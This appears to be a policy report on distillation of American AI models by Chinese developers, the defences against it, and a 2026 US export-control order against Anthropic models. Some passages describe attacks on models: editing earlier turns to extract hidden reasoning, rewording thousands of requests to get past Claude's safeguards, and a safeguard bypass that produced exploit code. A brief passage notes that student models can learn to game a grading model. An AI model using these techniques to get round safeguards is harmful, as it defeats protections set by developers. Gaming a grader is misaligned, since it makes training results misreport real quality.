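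Training on a teacher model's outputs can save a lot of compute. Suppose the student model solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time and the teacher solves it 50% of the time. The student's developer would need about 100 attempts to get one correct solution from its own model but only about two from the teacher, and the teacher's attempts run on American chips. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

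### Using a strong model as a grader

A developer can also use an American model in reinforcement learning, to score the attempts that the student model writes. Automatic tests can score a program but not a research plan. A strong model can score the plan against a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to score a student model's answers for training. If the student writes four answers and Claude gives them 3, 5, 5 and 7 out of 10, the average is 5. Training then makes the answer that scored 7 more likely and the one that scored 3 less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as they were.

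Grading costs little because the teacher returns only a short judgement. The developer also doesn't need to see the teacher's hidden reasoning. The student might become better than its teacher at some tasks, since judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But the student can learn to exploit the teacher's grading mistakes, for example by writing long, confident answers that score well but are wrong.

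### How much a student gains

For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected reasoning from Google's Gemini on 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on those 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on 1,000 random examples raised it only to 36.7%, while training on all 59,000 raised it to 53.3%. Careful selection therefore mattered much more than volume. The result also suggests that the model had already acquired most of the relevant ability in pretraining, and that the examples mainly taught it to use it.

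DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The distilled copy scored much higher and needed less compute. No one disputes that this distillation was legitimate, because DeepSeek used its own model to prepare the examples.

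*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) used a much weaker teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers started with 10,000 prompts and kept only the reasoning that led to a correct answer.

Anthropic's experiment is closest to the actual dispute. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, the company trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems.

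| Experiment | Test | Student's score | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s1* | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 26.7% before distillation |
| DeepSeek R1 | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 47.0% with reinforcement learning instead |
| *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* | AIME 2024 | 14.4% | 8.9% before distillation |
| *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* | AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 2.2% before distillation |
| Anthropic | SWE-bench Verified | 80.4% | 71.8% with summarised reasoning |

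In Anthropic's comparison, the student trained on full reasoning solved about 43 more of the 500 problems than the one trained on summaries. The comparison does not include the student's score before any distillation, so it reveals little about the total benefit. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found that students trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries in programming and defensive security. Both companies published these results to justify hiding their models' reasoning, but the effect is in the direction one would expect from the other experiments.

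### What transfers and what does not

Methods of reasoning seem to transfer well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distilling a frontier model can help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible because a model that has learned to plan and check its work can do so in many fields.

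Factual knowledge transfers less well. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but gained little on tasks that the examples didn't cover. A student model gets its broad knowledge from pretraining on trillions of words, which even millions of answers can't replace.

Distillation also doesn't reliably transfer a teacher model's refusal to help with dangerous requests. Developers collect examples of the teacher doing useful work, so the training data contains few refusals unless they add them. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite this as a safety reason to oppose distillation, which they also have a commercial interest in preventing.

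Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April 2026 that capabilities copied this way are fragile, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The *s1* result partly supports him, because a model that has learned from a narrow set of examples may do well on a benchmark but worse on unfamiliar work. But a developer with millions of varied examples and its own reinforcement learning can fix much of this weakness.

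### What American companies and agencies have alleged

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over three quarters of the exchanges to MiniMax and less than 1% to DeepSeek. DeepSeek still got much of the public attention, partly because OpenAI had warned American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to copy leading American models, as JBizNews' *U.S. State Department Orders Global Warning About Alleged China AI Thefts* describes.

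Anthropic's later counts were much higher. In June, it told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). In September, it accused seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
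|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | none | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. If the June count for Alibaba was complete, the company must then have averaged more than 2 million exchanges a day until the end of July. That is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have later identified more of Alibaba's accounts.

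Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, rather than to collect more. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also secretly sent some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its Kimi model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers. If so, the customers did not know that Anthropic was receiving their data, which in one case included surveillance records from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

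Anthropic's evidence would be hard to explain innocently, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic says it linked accounts to companies through internet addresses, payment methods and technical data attached to requests. It also says it matched some of Moonshot's data to the public profiles of senior staff, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The exact split between companies is uncertain because several used the same resellers. Some accounts in Alibaba's network carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

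The accusations also help Anthropic's case for strict chip controls. In February, the company argued that much of China's progress depends on American models, so people are wrong to treat that progress as evidence that the controls have failed.

The US government largely endorsed the accusations in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. They judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they did not allege that it had directed them.

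The agencies' support makes the basic accusation more credible, and they could draw on evidence from several American developers. But those developers hold most of the account records, so the agencies' support is not fully independent confirmation.

The agencies also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing V3's 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and said at the time that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

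China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance, Osmonbekov reported. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. DeepSeek had earlier said that V3's training data came from crawling the web and that it had not intentionally used data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. DeepSeek could still have collected such data unintentionally, since the web contains a great deal of text written by ChatGPT. The denial concerns one older model and does not address the later accusations about Claude.

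### How large these volumes are

An exchange can be anything from a one-line answer to a long piece of programming work. At an assumed average of 5,000 tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain:

151 million × 5,000 ≈ 755 billion tokens

The distilled data would be about 5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. It would be about 2% of the available Chinese training data, which Tang Jie of Z.AI put at 30 to 50 trillion tokens. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pretraining.

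The later stages of training need much less data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were enough to greatly improve a 32-billion-parameter model, and Alibaba's exchanges outnumber them by almost 190 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because a model may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task. At 50 exchanges per task, Alibaba would have collected about 3 million completed tasks, still almost four times DeepSeek's total. Filtering would reduce the number further, but Alibaba would probably have had more good examples than it needed for this kind of training.

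The cost would be low by the standards of frontier AI. Generating 755 billion tokens would cost about $19 million at $25 per million output tokens, the list price of the Claude Opus models that Alibaba targeted. Prompts would cost extra, perhaps a lot for long programming sessions. Uren writes that Chinese resellers charge 70% to 90% less than official prices, partly because they use free sign-up credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers.

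### What Chinese documents show

Most accusations come from American companies and officials, so Chinese sources are a useful check on them. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Its findings, which AsiaOne published, show that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. Companies have built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

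In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They roughly doubled the set by translating the answers with GPT-4o mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, and used a final set of 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

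In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among several AI agents.

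These papers confirm that Chinese researchers use the outputs of American models and see little reason to hide it. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because most of the projects Reuters describes are small and use American models that were no longer the best available. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models.

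An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military uses. Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to advance defence capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Such training bears directly on the aim of keeping American AI from China's armed forces. Account bans are unlikely to stop it, because a research team that needs only a few thousand answers can get them through almost any reseller.

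### Is distillation the main reason the gap narrowed?

American and Chinese officials discussed the issue in Chengdu in July 2026. US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

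An American official familiar with those talks told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The argument for the American view is that Chinese developers would not have gone to so much trouble for a trivial benefit. They worked hard to get Claude's reasoning, replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and concentrated on programming and agent tasks, where commercial competition is strongest. But distillation cost little, so their effort shows only that it was worth more than the small amount they spent.

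The case for the other view includes methods that Chinese developers could not have learned from the ordinary answers of American models. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers found algorithms that cut the computation needed for "attention", the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others, by about a factor of ten.

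DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model, without giving it worked examples from any teacher model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71%. This is good but imperfect evidence that a Chinese developer could produce strong reasoning without copying it, because the American agencies allege that distilled data went into V3 too.

In the model of delay from earlier in the report, halving the compute that a developer needs for a given capability shortens its lag by three to five months. If distillation halved the compute that Chinese developers need, it would cancel the extra delay that strict enforcement of the chip controls would cause in 2027. But nobody has measured how much compute distillation saves for a frontier model, and the saving could be much smaller than a factor of two for some types of task and much larger for others.

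Distillation probably helped Chinese developers a lot with programming and agent skills, and much less with pretraining and efficiency. The public evidence is not enough to establish that it is the main reason Chinese models are as good as they are. That would require an estimate of how good the same models would have been without American outputs, and neither government has published one.

### The defences of autumn 2026

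American developers responded by making reasoning harder to extract, looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, and raising the cost of repeated attempts.

The first type of defence targets a common trick in which an attacker changes the earlier part of a conversation to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's "preserved thinking" stops customers from editing what came before the reasoning. Anthropic says it first applied to new API accounts and now covers all API accounts on the two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. OpenAI introduced a similar restriction and also scans the instructions its models send to other software for hidden reasoning.

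Classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognise attacks, check individual requests. Other systems look for groups of accounts that share payment details or send thousands of variations on one prompt. Anthropic now imposes tighter limits on accounts that repeatedly attempt attacks. Since 24 September, it has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

Early results from defenses against distillation look good. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates a reduction in harvested data of around 90% to 99%. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI described its approach in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November.

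These numbers may be inaccurate for several reasons. A company can only count the data collection it notices. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) warns that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another, so tests that don't specify the attacker tend to make defences look better than they are. Internal tests also use known methods, while a determined developer will look for new ones. One Chinese developer tried more than 12,000 differently worded requests on Claude to find the few that worked, then used those on a larger scale.

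Even if Anthropic's defences cut Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90% to 99%, the remaining 1.5 million to 15 million may be enough for training. At 50 exchanges per task, that is 30,000 to 300,000 completed tasks, compared with the 1,000 examples in *s1*. The remaining exchanges might be less valuable, though, if they contain summaries instead of full reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning also does little to stop developers from using an American model as a grader or buying conversation records from a reseller. SenseTime allegedly bought such records, and MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company.

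Attackers can also switch to less protected models. Zhipu gave up on collecting cyber skills from Claude Fable because of the model's safeguards, and its employees moved to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar defences. The Business Times has linked the crackdown to possible delays in Chinese releases.

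### What the defences cost ordinary users

Some developers edit earlier messages for good reasons, such as shortening a long conversation to save money, and now have to change their programs. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to 许. That could be up to 1,000 in every million, and customers pay for the blocked requests.

Customers also can no longer see what the model is doing. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous agent is making a mistake, ideally before the agent deletes something important. Summaries only partly solve this because, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out, they can leave out key steps or introduce errors.

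Researchers have also tried altering the reasoning the teacher shows so that a student learns little from it. Stronger versions of this defence can make the teacher less accurate or less fluent, according to *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), and every customer would then get a slightly worse model.

The three American agencies recommended a more targeted version, in which developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. An attacker who doesn't know about the alterations may then train on bad data. But The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Anthropic had already faced a backlash in June 2026 for quietly downgrading some requests to Claude Fable 5, and agreed to tell users when it did so, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After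 backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

The companies bear costs as well. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. A developer that cares mainly about short-term sales would have little reason to look hard for distillers.

### Whether American developers do the same

China's commerce ministry responded in July 2026 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. This may well be true, because Chinese open-weight models are free and widely used in the United States. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so an American company that distilled it would be using the model as its developer intended. The accusation would be more serious if it concerned models whose terms forbid distillation.

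A more serious charge is that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. The training data included enormous amounts of text from the web and books, and many of the writers objected. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That history weakens the companies' moral complaint about others learning from their models' outputs. It does not excuse using stolen card details and API keys, which harms their owners even if distillation itself is acceptable.

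## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

American companies ban distillation and Chinese-owned customers by contract, so each company can relax its own bans. A government rule would bind them all. But BIS regulates exports, and a customer who sends Claude a question receives only text. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless required Anthropic to get an export licence before foreigners could use two of its models. That order was lawful only if a model is an item the EAR cover, answering a query counts as exporting or releasing that item, and some provision lets BIS require a licence for it.

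### The June 2026 order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that block most requests related to hacking. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

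Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. If so, this bypass gave Chinese hackers no ability they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down,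 but the government has not published any evidence against its account.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS had used the same tool to stop Nvidia's H20 sales. The letter required a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any destination or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. In export law, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer without a green card at Anthropic's headquarters, but not a Chinese citizen with one.

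Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can see a customer's billing address, payment card and internet address, but none of these shows the customer's nationality. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and Greenberg Traurig warned those companies that they might have to work out which of their own employees and contractors were foreign. Collecting identity documents from so many users would have taken weeks at best.

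The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex to a second letter, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared more about who used the model than about its safeguards.

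On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that in over 99% of cases blocks the technique Amazon found, though it also flags more harmless programming requests. As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported.

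### Is a model an item under the EAR?

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the blueprint for a machine. Model weights fit these categories fairly well, since a developer could send them abroad like any other file. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their weights. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself as controlled technology. The firm also says the letter does not identify any other item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use. The regulatory definition of technology does include "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it meant things like engineering models.

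At the time, the Commerce Control List still had an entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The entry came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and required a licence to send the weights to any country, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States and close allies. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

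Some commentary in June said the rule was already gone. In principle, the department could have revived the rule's entry on model weights, 4E091, instead of writing a letter about military intelligence. That would not have stopped foreigners from querying the models, however, because customers never receive the weights. By Kaplan's account, Anthropic also trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, the entry's threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered them.

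BIS can still use the EAR to restrict exports of model weights, even though the entry was removed. Goods, software and technology that the regulations cover but the list does not mention fall into a residual class, EAR99, which BIS can restrict according to who receives them and what for. An American developer would need a licence to send its weights to a company on the Entity List, but probably not to send them to an unlisted company in Beijing with no known military or intelligence connection. American law therefore currently controls the chips that train a frontier model more strictly than the model itself. This makes little practical difference as long as developers keep their best weights to themselves for commercial reasons.

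### Does answering a query export anything?

BIS has answered similar questions about cloud computing three times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) left rented computing power outside the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider was also not the exporter of any results a foreign customer took abroad. Because the service was outside the regulations, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. This helps explain why Anthropic had no system for doing so seventeen years later.

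Under the 2009 opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or a nonpublic technical manual would still be exporting it. BIS also said that a separate rule on weapons, section 744.6, could restrict a service even when nothing was exported.

In a 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who maintained its systems, because the company was not the exporter of the data its customers stored there. No other main American export agency had issued formal guidance on the cloud by then, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013).

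The third opinion covers the case most like using an AI model over the internet. A company asked about an online shop whose customers run an application on the seller's server and never download it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that no software is exported when a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. The application was encryption software that BIS restricted for some foreign governments, but even those governments could use it on an American server without a licence. DeButts (2014), a lawyer, wrote that this opinion completed the guidance on how companies could sell cloud services to foreigners without triggering export rules.

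On this reasoning, a person in Shanghai who queries Claude is not receiving an export of Claude. But the 2014 opinion adds that "there may be export of technology in this context". This caveat matters more for AI than for the software of 2014, which mostly returned the customer's own data in another form, because a model's answer can contain information the customer never had. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled item, Anthropic might well have exported technology. Rozenshtein writes that the definition of technology arguably covers such answers, including ones that would help with a cyberattack.

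That argument could justify controls on dangerous answers, but not a ban on asking a model for a recipe or a translation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter referred to the models, not to particular outputs. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it, and an answer the model has not yet written gives only potential access.

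The department needed the deemed-export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats a release of technology or source code to a foreigner as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release has to reveal the technology, so a foreign researcher at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives a release. A foreign customer in Chicago who reads Claude's answers does not see the weights, the architecture or the source code.

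The department could reply that distillation narrows the difference, because a competitor with enough of a model's answers can copy much of what the model can do. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code, the version it runs. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make answering a query one.

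This argument is convincing for ordinary customers but less so for a campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges, because there the extraction actually happened and was not just possible. Even so, Alibaba would have received answers, not the model, so BIS would have to explain what item was exported.

Advisory opinions do not bind BIS in the way a statute would. Each answers one company's question based on the facts it supplied, and BIS can change its position. But Mayer Brown points out that all three were still on the bureau's website in June 2026 and that the industry had widely relied on them. The letter neither withdrew them nor explained why they did not apply.

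### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS the authority it seems to lack. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act to cover a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under American jurisdiction, according to Congress Docket's summary, *Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, and it does not appear to have gone further by early December.

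Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that current law does not cover remote access, since the House would otherwise have had no need to pass it. The bill's passage suggests this but does not prove it, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to settle a doubt. BIS's own behaviour is stronger evidence. In November 2026 it restricted rented compute by requiring licences for the chips that go into data centres, which would be an awkward method if it thought it could license remote use directly.

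The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with rented chips, and its effect on models is less certain. The bill would remove the objection that a query is not an export, but BIS would still have to treat the model as an item, and no entry on the control list has covered models since November.

### The two powers in the letter

The letter relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act and section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The two provisions do different things, and each has a weakness.

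Section 4817 concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on them, including by informing a person that a licence is required. A new model that is unusually good at hacking plausibly qualifies as an emerging technology, but the controls apply to technologies that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the required interagency and public-notice process (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, so there was no past practice to show how much process is enough.

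Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, because an is-informed letter does not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). That is a reasonable description of how such letters normally work, but it makes it look less likely that the Commerce Department had identified Fable 5 as an emerging technology in the way section 4817 requires.

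Section 744.22(b) needs no such process. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or certain other countries will get the item. Mayer Brown thinks public information about the models' hacking abilities gives this concern a factual basis. But the order is broader than the concern, which is about a few intelligence services. It also requires a licence for a hospital in Denmark and a student in Ohio with a Brazilian passport, which Mayer Brown says is without precedent.

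The department could defend the June order's breadth as a precaution against diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer would probably hide that role when registering, and could use a front company in Denmark. BIS uses similar reasoning to require licences for chips going to Malaysia. But BIS names the countries where it sees a high risk of diversion, while the June order did not distinguish between countries. The order also did nothing to stop an officer who worked through a willing American. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that is-informed letters usually concern particular recipients and often come before a public rule.

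Section 744.22(b) applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers of items subject to the EAR, and section 4817 authorises controls on exports. Neither section makes querying a model an export. If the advisory opinions are right, the letter lacked authority over ordinary customers, however serious the threat from Chinese intelligence was. It would have had a much stronger legal basis if it had restricted only who could receive the weights.

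### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

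Export-control decisions are unusually hard to challenge in court. The Act exempts them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. A company has a better chance if it argues that the department had no power to act at all, and Legion had a strong argument for that.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and the court does not appear to have ruled on its legality by early December. Courts generally dismiss a case as moot when nothing is left for them to stop. The government has argued this about export controls before. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for 3D-printed guns, challenged a State Department control on them. After the department stopped regulating the files, it argued that the claims were moot (*Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, US District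 Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023). Legion can reply that Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, so the dispute could easily return.

The department therefore dropped the order but kept the theory behind it. Another developer that receives such a letter will have to choose, as Anthropic did, between complying within hours and risking criminal penalties to test the law.

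### How the government came to influence who gets new models

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review of frontier models. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. After the letter, it was less clear what would happen to a developer that declined the review.

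On 26 June, OpenAI delayed the full public release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with the government. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes them as government-approved, which implies that officials had a larger role. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company considered the reviews unsustainable.

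No export order covered GPT-5.6, so OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the process can be when the government has just applied export controls to a competitor. At the July hearing, according to S&P Global, Kessler said companies now know that BIS can restrict a model's distribution if its developer ignores the process in the executive order. The threat works even if the legal theory is weak, because a developer loses far more from a few weeks offline than from a short delay.

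The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* calls the order the mandatory clearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. It also objects that the government published no criteria and applied export controls to a company it was already fighting in court. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter, Kessler said, "It wasn't based on a phone call", and pointed to the Commerce Department's own assessments of frontier models. But Anthropic says researchers at the department's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not explained why an emergency order was needed if the safeguards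 were that strong.

Anthropic did not object to government control in itself, but it wants a law that gives the government power to block unsafe models and applies equally to all developers. It has also promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and compute and staff to test them. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models with equally dangerous capabilities and fewer safeguards.

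### Open weights and free speech

Many of those Chinese models are open-weight, and American export law does not control open weights. Section 734.7 of the EAR excludes published technology and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Once a developer posts its weights publicly, anyone can lawfully download them, including a Chinese military laboratory. The 4E091 entry had kept this exclusion.

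Because the exclusion covers widely disseminated software, Harvard Law Review suggests that it might have given Anthropic "a plausible out". That seems doubtful, because the exclusion protects things the public can freely copy. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none could download it, and Anthropic's terms restrict what they may do with its answers.

The exclusion for published weights gives developers an odd incentive to publish. A developer that keeps its weights secret and monitors its users can receive a letter like Lutnick's, while one that publishes its weights and gives up all control over them is exempt. BIS wrote the exclusion into its own regulations and could try to narrow it, for instance by removing models above some level of hacking ability. But it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, and it would have to deal with the First Amendment's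 protection of free speech.

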